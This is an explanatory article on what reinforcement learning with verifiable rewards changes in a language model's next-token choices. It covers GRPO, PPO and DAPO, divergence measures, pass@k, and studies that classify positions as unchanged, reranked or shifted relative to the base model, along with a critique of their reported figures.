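# What reinforcement learning changes token by token in a language model: reranked candidates and new choices

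## How a model picks each token and what reinforcement learning adjusts

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, successful attempts receive a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. The gains in mathematics can be large. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning alone raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

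A gain like that is a single number for a whole test, so it doesn't show what changed in the model's token choices. To find out, researchers compare the model before the training under study (the base model) with the same model afterwards (the RL model). They give both models the same text and record which token each gives the highest probability to at every position. Most of the studies that work this way date from 2025 and 2026, and most use open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics. The two models agree at most positions, so the interest is in the few where they differ.

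### From prefix to token

At each step the model takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus every token written so far. It computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from it, the token joins the prefix, and the process repeats. Changing one token therefore changes the input to every later step.

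Suppose a model has just written "so x = 4." in the middle of a solution, and its vocabulary has only five tokens (real vocabularies have tens of thousands or more). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Base rank | Candidate | Base model | Base model at temperature 0.6 | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Therefore | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 2 | So | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Wait | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
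| 4 | Now | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5 | But | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, called the greedy token. In this example, the greedy token is "Therefore" for the base model and "Wait" for the RL model. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the base model would write "Wait" about one time in seven. A token's base rank is its position when the base model's candidates are ranked from most to least probable. "Wait" is the third most probable, so its base rank is 3.

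Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the leading candidates, as the fourth column shows. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so no setting can make "Wait" the base model's greedy token. This is one way the RL model in the table differs from a base model whose distribution has only been sharpened.

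### Entropy and divergence

Some positions leave a model almost no choice and others leave a good deal. Entropy measures the difference:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and the logarithm is natural. In the table, the base model's entropy is 1.37, not far below the maximum of 1.61 that five equally likely candidates would give. If "4" has probability 0.98 just after "2 + 2 =" and four other tokens have 0.005 each, the entropy is 0.13. Long mathematical answers contain many such low-entropy positions, where the model is finishing a number or copying out an expression.

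To compare two models at one position, researchers often use Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For the RL model's probabilities q and the base model's probabilities p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows as they separate. It is 0.34 for the RL model in the table and the base model with no temperature adjustment. Swapping the two models gives 0.27, so the measure depends on direction. It also becomes infinite if q gives some probability to a token to which p gives none. For these reasons, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba used Jensen–Shannon divergence instead in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). This measure averages the KL divergences of the two models' distributions from their average, so it is symmetric and stays between 0 and log 2, about 0.69.

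The divergence between the distributions before and after training doesn't determine whether the top-ranked token changes. Training might raise a token's probability from 0.55 to 0.95 and leave the greedy choice the same, or swap two leading candidates at 0.34 and 0.33, which changes the greedy choice but barely changes the distribution. Studies that count changed greedy tokens therefore measure something different from studies that count high-divergence positions.

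### Why "new" cannot mean "previously impossible"

Softmax gives every token a positive probability because the exponential of any number is positive. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) points this out and proposes an alternative that can return exact zeros. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *The Invisible Leash* that a base model already gives non-zero probability to every finite answer that the generation rules allow, including all the correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

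People wouldn't call a tiny chance of producing an answer an ability. A useful definition of new behaviour therefore needs a probability threshold below which an answer counts as out of reach in practice, and whether a behaviour counts as new can depend on the threshold chosen.

Sampling software often excludes the least likely candidates. A common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of leading candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, the base model in the table would never write "But", because the probabilities of the first four candidates already add up to more than 0.95. The sampler's settings exclude "But", although the model's own probability for it is still 0.05.

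### The training loop

Most of these studies examine models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a set of open models and training recipes, introduced the name for its final training stage. The rewards are "verifiable" because a program can check the result. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it runs the code against tests. The intermediate reasoning receives no separate reward.

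DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME figures above, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions. The model sampled 16 answers to each question at temperature 1, a rule-based checker scored them for correctness and format, and the algorithm updated the parameters. The next step began with the updated model.

The update raises the probability of the tokens in rewarded answers and lowers it for the tokens in the others. How hard it pushes depends on a quantity called the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), computes it by comparing each answer with the other answers to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

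A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a question are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so each right answer has a stronger effect on the update when right answers are rarer. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

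When the reward arrives only at the end, every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. In a correct solution of 3,000 tokens, the decisive step, the commas and any mistakes that didn't spoil the result all get the same advantage. Most greedy choices still stay the same, partly because of the softmax formula. If an update could change the scores at one position directly, it would raise the score of a sampled token with a positive advantage in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. The increase is therefore small when the sampled token was already very likely. A token at 0.98 gets a factor of 0.02, while "Wait" in the table gets 0.85.

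By the same arithmetic, if "Therefore" appeared in a wrong answer, its score would fall and the scores of the other candidates would rise, each in proportion to its own probability. The score of "So", at 0.25, would rise five times as much as that of "But", at 0.05. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also concludes, from a gradient analysis of training on wrong answers alone, that suppressing a faulty step shifts its probability to alternatives the model already favoured.

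The algorithm learns only from answers sampled from the current model. A token with a probability of one in a million at some position will almost never appear in a group of 16 answers, so the algorithm can almost never reward it there directly.

This gives some reason to expect training to promote candidates from near the top of the base model's list, but it doesn't prove that. Real updates change parameters that all positions share, so a token that never appeared at one position can still rise there because of what the model learned elsewhere. Training also runs for thousands of steps, each starting from the parameters the last one produced.

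Two relatives of GRPO, called PPO and DAPO, come up repeatedly in the experiments. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, for reinforcement learning in general. PPO limits each update by removing the incentive to move a choice's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value when the model sampled it. GRPO keeps this limit but drops the second network, similar in size to the model, that PPO normally trains to estimate advantages. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a variant of GRPO that raises the upper limit to 28%, skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and removes the penalty that standard GRPO places on KL divergence from a reference model.

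The upper limit matters most for unlikely tokens. Under the 20% rule, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 in one round of sampling and updating, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping slows the rise of rare tokens but doesn't prevent it, because increases compound over rounds. A token that reached the limit every round would go from 0.01 to above 0.5 in 22 rounds, or in 16 under DAPO's limit.

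### One attempt and many

Papers on this topic often use two accuracy measures. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The two can differ widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that their code-writing model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

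They also gave the usual way to estimate pass@k. Draw n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k from the n contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 45%. The test score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

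Pass@1 and pass@50 can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each with probability 0.1 per attempt, while an RL model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Pass@1 is 10% for the base model and 45% for the RL model. At 50 attempts, the base model reaches about 99%, while the RL model stays at 50%. Temperature also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, since variety helps only when there are many attempts.

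### Two questions that are easy to confuse

When the RL model's greedy token differs from the base model's, training may have reordered candidates that the base model already ranked highly, or it may have produced a choice to which the base model gave very little probability. The token's base rank gives a direct way to check. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the base model's top five candidates as the cutoff, which would make "Wait" in the table a case of reordering.

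Researchers dispute whether the model's behaviour is new, and base ranks can't settle the question alone because they describe single choices. Suppose a particular solution depends on twenty choices like "Wait", each a familiar candidate at base rank 3 with a probability of 0.15 under the base model. The chance that the base model makes all twenty is about 3 in 10^17, so in practice it would never write that solution, though it might well reach the same answer by another route. Conversely, a token from base rank 50 may only replace one stock opening phrase with another. A claim about new behaviour therefore also needs evidence about the answers that the choices add up to.

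## Early counts from chat tuning and supervised fine-tuning

The rank comparison comes from research on chat assistants. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then rewards answers that score well with a second model trained to predict people's preferences. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues trained a capable assistant, LIMA, using SFT on only 1,000 examples, and suggested that this kind of training mostly teaches a style of answering. Their evidence was indirect, whereas *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined individual tokens.

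### Replaying a chat model's answers

They had a chat model write a greedy answer to each prompt. At each position, they gave the base model the same prefix and looked up the base rank of the chat model's token. They called a position unshifted if the base rank was 1, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was above 3 (Akgül and colleagues later drew the line at 5). They tested three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 prompts, of which 800 were ordinary requests and 200 were attempts to provoke harmful answers.

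The base Llama-2 model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted. In the paper's 2024 conference version, Lin and colleagues reported that 4.8% of tokens were shifted for Vicuna, another assistant built on Llama-2, and 5.2% for Mistral-Instruct.

The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens carrying factual content were usually unshifted. For example, when the prompt asked for the smallest breed of dog, the base model also ranked the key word of the answer, "Chihuahua", first. But "style" is a loose description of some of these shifted tokens, since a "cannot" near the start can turn an answer into a refusal. Shifted tokens were also not very rare. Llama-2-chat's answers averaged about 247 words, so a rate of 7.8% means roughly 20 or more shifted tokens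 per answer.

If training mostly teaches style, a good prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues gave untuned base models a general instruction and three carefully styled example answers, then had OpenAI's models grade the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities such as helpfulness and safety. With this prompt, the Mistral base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral-Instruct. The smaller Llama-2 base model averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues warned that mathematics and coding might still need training, and most of the later token studies use mathematics.

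The shifts also faded as an answer went on. After about the fifth token, the average base rank was below 5, and near the end the base model gave the chat model's tokens probabilities close to 1. Part of this fading comes from the replay itself, because the base model receives the chat model's opening and only has to continue in the same manner. Given "Thank you for asking! The", it can complete the answer about dogs fluently. A 77.7% match therefore doesn't mean that the base model would have written 77.7% of the answer by itself.

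The shifted share fades differently in mathematical solutions after RLVR. In *Think Outside the Policy*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the same cut-off at rank 3 to solutions to MATH-500, a common test set of 500 competition problems. With GRPO, the shifted share held fairly steady for the first 60% of a solution and then dropped steeply. They interpret the drop as a failure to keep exploring. Another possible explanation is that the end of a solution mostly restates results and formats the answer, which leaves the model few choices to make.

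The 2023 counts are limited evidence about reinforcement learning. Llama-2-chat went through both SFT and RLHF, while the other two assistants had only SFT. The Llama-2 pair had the largest share of shifted tokens, but the assistants also differed in their training data and in how they answered, so we can't tell which stage produced the difference.

### Training the same model both ways

A fairer test trains the same base model separately with each method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics problems. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions, discarded those with wrong answers and trained the 14B model to imitate the rest. Qwen3-32B can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, so they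 trained one SFT model on each kind of solution.

The RL model scored higher than the SFT model trained on direct replies and stayed closer to the base model. On MATH-500, the base model scored 60.4%, the SFT model 77.2% and the RL model 87.8%. The RL model's KL divergence from the base model on that test was 0.084, against 0.372 for the SFT model. The relative gap was larger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The RL model's divergence there was 0.019, against 0.283 for the SFT model. The SFT model's accuracy on IFEval fell to 41.4% from the base model's 69.2%, while the RL model's was 70.0%.

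Huan and colleagues also compared each written token's rank in the trained model with its rank in the base model. The average difference was 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the same SFT model. These averages don't show how many tokens moved. If 1 token in 100 jumps from 99th place to first and the other 99 don't move, the average is also 0.98.

The counts of tokens that changed rank come from two example answers. In a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 of the RL model's tokens and 390 of the SFT model's changed rank, although both models got the right answer. In a resignation email, the counts were 14 for the RL model and 158 for the SFT model.

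Those totals exaggerate the contrast, because the SFT answers were much longer. In the email task, the SFT model fell into a loop, and the printed version omits 3,120 repetitive tokens. If the count of 158 covers the whole answer, fewer than 1 token in 20 changed rank, which is close to the rate in the RL model's email of about 240 words. That rate may understate how often SFT changes rankings in ordinary text, since repeated text is easy for any model to predict. We can't calculate a rate for the puzzle, because the printed SFT answer seems to be abridged. The list of moved tokens includes "Hmm" and "matrices", but neither word appears in that answer.

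In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) report the share of positions in each of the three categories that Lin and colleagues used. They rewrote programming-contest problems as everyday word problems with answers computed by a program, then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and with GRPO. The models had already been instruction-trained, so "base model" in these rows means the instruction-trained model before this new training. The paper gives one set of shares per method, without a breakdown by model. The last column below, calculated from the other three, is the share of changed greedy choices that came from the base model's second or third place.

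| Study | Trained model | Base rank 1 | Base rank 2–3 | Base rank above 3 | Changed choices from rank 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-chat (SFT and RLHF) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% | 65% |
| Lin and colleagues | Vicuna (SFT) | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% | 73% |
| Lin and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct (SFT) | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% | 74% |
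| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 96% |

The four rows that involve SFT have similar numbers, even though the models and tasks have little in common. GRPO changed the greedy choice at only about 5% of positions, compared with about 21% for SFT, and its share of tokens from beyond third place was more than twenty times smaller. GRPO still gained more than SFT on mathematics with all three models, although the difference was small for Qwen3-8B, which rose from 66.7% to 69.4% with GRPO and to 69.1% with SFT.

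Zhang and colleagues also report that SFT mostly shifted words of instruction and description, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", while GRPO shifted words closer to the calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "operation". Only about 1 token in 500 counts as shifted with GRPO, so the GRPO list comes from a far smaller share of the text than the SFT list.

This comparison makes the small shifts after RL informative. Two versions of one model share nearly all their training, so they will agree on spelling, routine arithmetic and copied expressions almost regardless of the last stage. Replay raises the agreement further. If every kind of fine-tuning left 95% of greedy choices unchanged and took almost nothing from beyond third place, we would learn nothing about RL from seeing the same result after RL. The SFT rows suggest that agreement of around 80% doesn't require RL. The rise from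 there to 95% needs explaining, as does the near absence of tokens from beyond third place.

Differences in training settings may explain part of this result. Huan and colleagues ran both methods for about 140 steps, but the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was fifty times higher for SFT. Zhang and colleagues used a rate five times higher for SFT and trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for GRPO. They also gave GRPO a small penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, which directly discourages the trained model from moving away from that reference.

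SFT doesn't always move a model far, either. Huan and colleagues also measured how much training displaced the internal activations of models that other groups had released. On mathematics, an SFT model called S1.1-32B moved 2.4 units and an RL model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, moved 2.6. The SFT model did move further on tasks that need no reasoning, 7.5 units against 1.1. The two had slightly different starting models, and activations aren't token ranks, but this is enough to rule out a simple rule that SFT always changes more. (*Sparse but Critical* makes its own comparison with SFT, which comes up below with the positions that change most.)

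### Whose text the model learns from

A good objection is that the SFT models learned from solutions prepared in advance, and in Huan and colleagues' experiment a different model wrote them. Training a model to imitate another writer's text is bound to change its token rankings more than training it on its own text.

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that RL rarely gets to reward. It raises the score of the next token in the given text by the same rule that RL applies to a rewarded token, but it doesn't have to wait for the model to write that token. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.001, SFT raises its score with a factor of 0.999 every time training reaches that token, while RL gets the chance only about once in 1,000 attempts at that position.

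If the reply is right, SFT on a model's own answers should change the model little. *RL's Razor* (2025) tests this with four training methods on a set of science questions. The methods differ in where the answers come from and whether the model also learns from bad ones.

| Source of the answers | Good answers only | Good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, during training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
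| Prepared in advance | SFT | SimPO |

The 1–0 Reinforce method gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers have no effect on the update, so the method amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. SimPO trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Here the good answers were the SFT texts, and the bad ones were another model's mistakes.

The two methods in the top row had much smaller KL divergence from the base model than the two in the bottom row, at the same accuracy. The difference came from whether the model was learning from its own current output, not from adding bad answers.

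It matters that the answers come from the current model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before the new training. SFT on answers that the starting model had generated once, before training, wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. This is a little surprising, because those answers are by definition likely under the starting model. One possible reason is that a fixed set of answers stops being the model's own text as training changes the model. Generating new answers for every pass through the data could reduce forgetting substantially, as could SFT on answers that a model produced during an RL run. The paper attributes RL's resistance to forgetting to this use of fresh output, not to a KL penalty or to the way the algorithm computes advantages.

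The reply is largely right, so the low counts after GRPO aren't evidence that rewards themselves preserve a model's rankings. The counts probably reflect the source of the training text, and repeated SFT on a model's own fresh, correct answers might leave the rankings about as intact. Low counts are still typical of RLVR, because it usually samples from the current model at every step. But the last two results concern KL divergence and forgetting, neither of which determines a token's rank. Counting base ranks after training with 1–0 Reinforce would test the explanation directly.

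## Sorting positions into unchanged, reranked and shifted

Lin et al. and Huang et al. started from text written by a trained model. Akgül et al. instead had the base model write the answers and recorded which token the RL model gave the highest probability at each position. They then sorted the positions into three classes by how highly the base model ranked that token. From the counts, they conclude that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has and doesn't add capabilities.

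### The three classes

Write x_<t for the prefix before position t, and p_B and p_R for the next-token probabilities of the base model and the RL model. Each model has a greedy token at that position:

b_t = argmax_v p_B(v | x_<t)

r_t = argmax_v p_R(v | x_<t)

Here argmax picks the token v with the highest probability. Let Top-5(p_B) be the five tokens to which the base model gives the highest probabilities. Position t is then

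- unchanged if r_t = b_t
- reranked if r_t ≠ b_t and r_t is in Top-5(p_B)
- shifted if r_t is not in Top-5(p_B)

A position's class depends only on how the base model ranks the RL model's greedy token. The position is unchanged if the rank is 1, reranked if it is 2 to 5, and shifted if it is greater than 5. Akgül and colleagues call unchanged positions "unshifted" and the RL model the "teacher".

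The procedure has four steps:

1. The base model receives a problem from MATH-500, with an instruction to solve it step by step and put the final answer in a box. It writes its answer at temperature 0, which by convention means greedy decoding.
2. The RL model reads the same prompt followed by the base model's answer. A language model computes a next-token distribution after every token it reads, so a single pass over the answer gives r_t at every position. The RL model writes nothing itself.
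3. At each position, a program looks up r_t in the base model's ranking and assigns the class.
4. The program counts each class and divides by the number of positions.

The positions in this table are invented. The "Wait" row uses the probabilities from the example at the start.

| Text so far ends with | Base model's greedy token | RL model's greedy token | Base rank of that token | Its probability, base → RL | Class with k = 5 | Class with k = 3 |
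|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | x | x | 1 | 0.55 → 0.95 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "so x = 4." | Therefore | Wait | 3 | 0.15 → 0.50 | Reranked | Reranked |
| "The area is" | the | half | 4 | 0.06 → 0.45 | Reranked | Shifted |
| "We get n = 7." | So | Check | 8 | 0.02 → 0.40 | Shifted | Shifted |
| "The root is" | 3 | − | 2 | 0.004 → 0.60 | Reranked | Reranked |

The token "half" has base rank 4, so it counts as reranked with a cut-off of 5 but as shifted with Lin and colleagues' cut-off of 3. The models are the same in both columns.

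A token can count as reranked even if the base model had no realistic chance of choosing it. The minus sign is an example. The base model puts almost all its probability on "3" as the root, and the minus sign ranks second with a probability of only 0.004. "Check" was five times as likely under the base model, yet it counts as shifted. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the base model would never write the minus sign there, because "3" alone passes the 0.95 limit.

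### The rates for four pairs of models

Akgül and colleagues report rates for four pairs, all built on Alibaba's Qwen models. They list SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection trained with GRPO, as the source of the Qwen2.5 GRPO model, and Open-Reasoner-Zero as the source of the PPO model. For Qwen3-4B they list General-Reasoner, which was trained on problems from several subjects with a second model judging the answers, so that pair isn't a pure case of training on mathematics with a rule-based checker. The last three columns below are calculated from the reported rates.

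| Base model and RL method | MATH-500 accuracy, base → RL | Reranked | Shifted | Mean base rank | Shifted share of disagreements | Disagreements per 1,000 tokens | Shifted per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 29.8% → 49.6% | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 0.9% | 21.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 58.6% → 65.6% | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 1.0% | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 58.6% → 73.2% | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 2.9% | 40.8 | 1.2 |
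| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 51.4% → 74.6% | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 0.9% | 23.1 | 0.2 |

The base model and the RL model choose the same token at 96% to 99% of positions. Where they differ, the RL model's token is among the base model's top five about 99% of the time after GRPO and 97% after PPO.

Akgül and colleagues describe these results more strongly than their table supports. The table has a non-zero shifted rate for every pair, but they write in the abstract that the promoted token "always" lies within the base model's top five, and in the text that they observed "zero shifted positions in any pair". The share of affected positions reaches 4.1% for the PPO pair, but the abstract gives a range of 1–3%.

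The mismatch seems to arise because the text's figures for reranked positions include every disagreement, which would leave nothing in the shifted class. The text gives a range of 1.0–4.1% for reranked positions, but the highest reranked rate in the table is 3.96%. Adding the shifted and reranked rates for each pair gives 1.04% to 4.08%, which rounds to the range in the text. The 2.11% given later for the smallest model is also the sum of its two rates.

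The exceptions are rare, but they matter to a claim that contains the word "always". The PPO model would be expected to produce about 1.2 shifted positions in a 1,000-token answer. If these fell at random, about 70% of answers of that length would contain at least one. The figure would be about 18% each for the 1.5B model and Qwen3-4B, and about 10% for the 7B model with GRPO. These estimates are rough because the shifted rates have only one or two significant digits. The table also doesn't show what the shifted tokens were, and they could be anything from a new reasoning step to unusual heading formatting.

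The two Qwen2.5-7B rows give the cleanest comparison, because both RL models started from the same base model and were run on the same answers. The PPO model's top token differed from the base model's about four times as often as the GRPO model's did. It fell outside the base model's top five about twelve times as often, although rounding means the true ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 25. The PPO model also gained twice as much accuracy.

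We can't attribute these differences to PPO itself, because the amount of training also differed. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on 57,000 problems and SimpleRL-Zoo on about 8,000, and Akgül and colleagues estimate the training costs at $6,300 and $600, respectively. Heavier training plausibly moves a model further and brings in more low-ranked tokens, but two models are weak evidence for this. Across different base models, the disagreement rate doesn't track the gain in accuracy. Qwen3-4B gained 23 points while disagreeing at 2.3% of positions, and the 7B model with PPO gained 15 points while disagreeing at 4.1%.

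### How much depends on the cut-off

There is no theoretical reason to set k at 5. Huang and colleagues use 3, as a rough way to count tokens that the base model would be unlikely to write. Lin and colleagues justify 3 by saying that a model is still likely to sample its second or third candidate, but that is true only where the model spreads its probability widely. It isn't true of the minus sign in the example.

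The choice of k affects how disagreements divide into reranked and shifted, but not how many positions count as disagreements. The share counted as reranked would range from none when k is 1 to all when k equals the size of the vocabulary.

Akgül and colleagues don't give rates for other cut-offs, but their mean base ranks limit how different those rates could be. The mean must cover only positions where the models disagree, because the unchanged positions would pull it close to 1. At a disagreement, the RL model's token has a base rank of at least 2. If a share s of these tokens had a base rank of 4 or more, the mean would be at least

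2(1 − s) + 4s = 2 + 2s

so s can be at most half the amount by which the mean exceeds 2. For the PPO model, with a mean of 2.39, s is at most about 20%. For the 7B model with GRPO, it is at most 7%.

A cut-off of 3 could therefore raise the PPO model's shifted rate from 0.12% of all positions to at most about 0.8%. For the other three pairs, the maximum would be between 0.1% and 0.3%. Shifted positions would still be rare, but their share of the PPO model's disagreements could grow from 3% to about 20%. These limits are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' comparison of GRPO and SFT, which used a cut-off of 3 and found that 0.2% of positions were shifted after GRPO.

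The same reasoning gives a lower limit on how often the RL model chose the base model's second choice. When the two models disagree, any token that isn't at base rank 2 has a rank of at least 3, so the share of such tokens can't exceed the mean rank minus 2. The RL model therefore chose the base model's second choice in at least 61% of disagreements for the PPO model and at least 86% for the 7B model with GRPO. Most disagreements are thus swaps between the base model's top two candidates, which is a stronger result than finding the chosen tokens in its top five.

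### Changes that leave the greedy token the same

The "Let" row counts as unchanged although the probability of "x" rises from 0.55 to 0.95. Greedy decoding picks "x" either way, but with sampling the label hides a large change. Suppose a solution depends on twenty such positions and fails if the model misses any of them. The base model gets all twenty right about 6 times in a million attempts, and the RL model does so more than a third of the time. Accuracy could therefore rise sharply without any reranked or shifted positions.

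In *Sparse but Critical*, the RL model and the base model had the same greedy token at about 30% of the positions where the JS divergence between them exceeded 0.1. The three-way count lists these positions as unchanged. The rise from 0.55 to 0.95 would be just above that threshold, with a divergence of about 0.12 if a single other token holds the remaining probability.

The opposite error also occurs, when a tiny change swaps two nearly tied candidates. Akgül and colleagues report that the base model's entropy is 8 to 13 times as high at reranked positions as at unchanged ones, so many reranked positions may have been near-ties. Such a swap matters a great deal with greedy decoding, which always picks the top candidate however small its lead, but hardly at all with sampling.

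Some disagreements don't change the text, because the classification compares tokens and models can often write the same string with different tokens, for example as one long token or two short ones. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) inspected 9,472 tokens that an RL model had supplied at disagreement positions. In 373 cases (3.9%), the text was the same. They used a different pair of models and harder problems, so the rate doesn't carry over directly to Akgül and colleagues' results. But it is larger than the share of disagreements classified as shifted for any of Akgül and colleagues' model pairs, so differences of this kind could account for some of their shifted positions.

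### Whose text the models read

The disagreement rate also depends on the text used to measure it. The studies differ in where that text comes from and in which token they look up in the base model's ranking.

| Study | Who wrote the text | Token looked up | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Base model, greedily | RL model's greedy token | 5 |
| Lin and colleagues | Tuned model, greedily | The written token | 3 |
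| Huang and colleagues | Trained model | The written token | 3 |
| Huan and colleagues | Fine-tuned model | The written token | None (average change in rank) |
| *Sparse but Critical* | RL model, with sampling | RL model's top three tokens | Several |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Both models together, with sampling | RL model's greedy token | None (any disagreement) |

Looking up the written token's base rank works well if the model chose the token greedily. If the model sampled it, the count reflects sampling randomness as well as the effects of training. For example, at the position after "so x = 4.", the base model samples something other than its greedy token 55% of the time. If it were compared with an exact copy of itself, more than half of the written tokens there would have a base rank above 1, even though nothing had changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues make the same point about a label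 they tested for locating disagreements. Akgül and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two models' greedy tokens.

Using the base model's text allows several RL models to be evaluated on the same answers, as the two 7B models were. But after the first disagreement, the RL model would have written something else. If disagreements were spread evenly, the first would come after about 50 tokens for the 1.5B model and about 25 for the PPO model. Roughly 95% of the counted positions in a 1,000-token answer would then lie in text that the RL model wouldn't have produced with greedy decoding. The rates therefore describe how the RL model would continue the base model's solution, not how it writes its own.

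The RL model's own solutions can contain prefixes that the base model would almost never write. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model that usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's greedy first token was mostly "To" or "Assistant". If we applied Akgül and colleagues' procedure to this pair, it would record one disagreement at the first position and then continue from the base model's token. It would never reach the text that follows the RL model's opening, so it couldn't show whether the RL model makes unfamiliar choices there.

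We can't tell from these studies whether the RL model's own text would give higher or lower rates. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found disagreements at 4.0% of positions in text that the two models wrote together, against 2.3% for Akgül and colleagues' Qwen3-4B pair, but the two studies used different RL models, problems and decoding. The 4.0% also depends on pooling all the tokens, which gives long answers more weight. Averaging the rate over answers gives 4.5%.

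Greedy decoding can also lower the disagreement rate. A base model decoded greedily can get stuck repeating itself, and repeated text is easy for both models to predict. Any answers that ended this way would add long runs of unchanged positions.

### The missing comparison

Akgül and colleagues' table doesn't include a comparison between two models that aren't related by RL training. One such comparison would run Qwen2.5-7B, before any RL, on the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measure how often the two disagree and how often the larger model's choice is among the smaller model's top five. If the second figure were also close to 99%, the 99% found after RL would mainly show that competent models rank similar continuations of a mathematical solution highly. If it were 80%, the RL result would be much more striking.

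Zhang and colleagues' comparison with SFT partly fills this gap by showing that the disagreement rate isn't always low after fine-tuning. But those models were trained from the same starting model, and the study used a cut-off of 3. A comparison on the same text with the same cut-off would still be useful.

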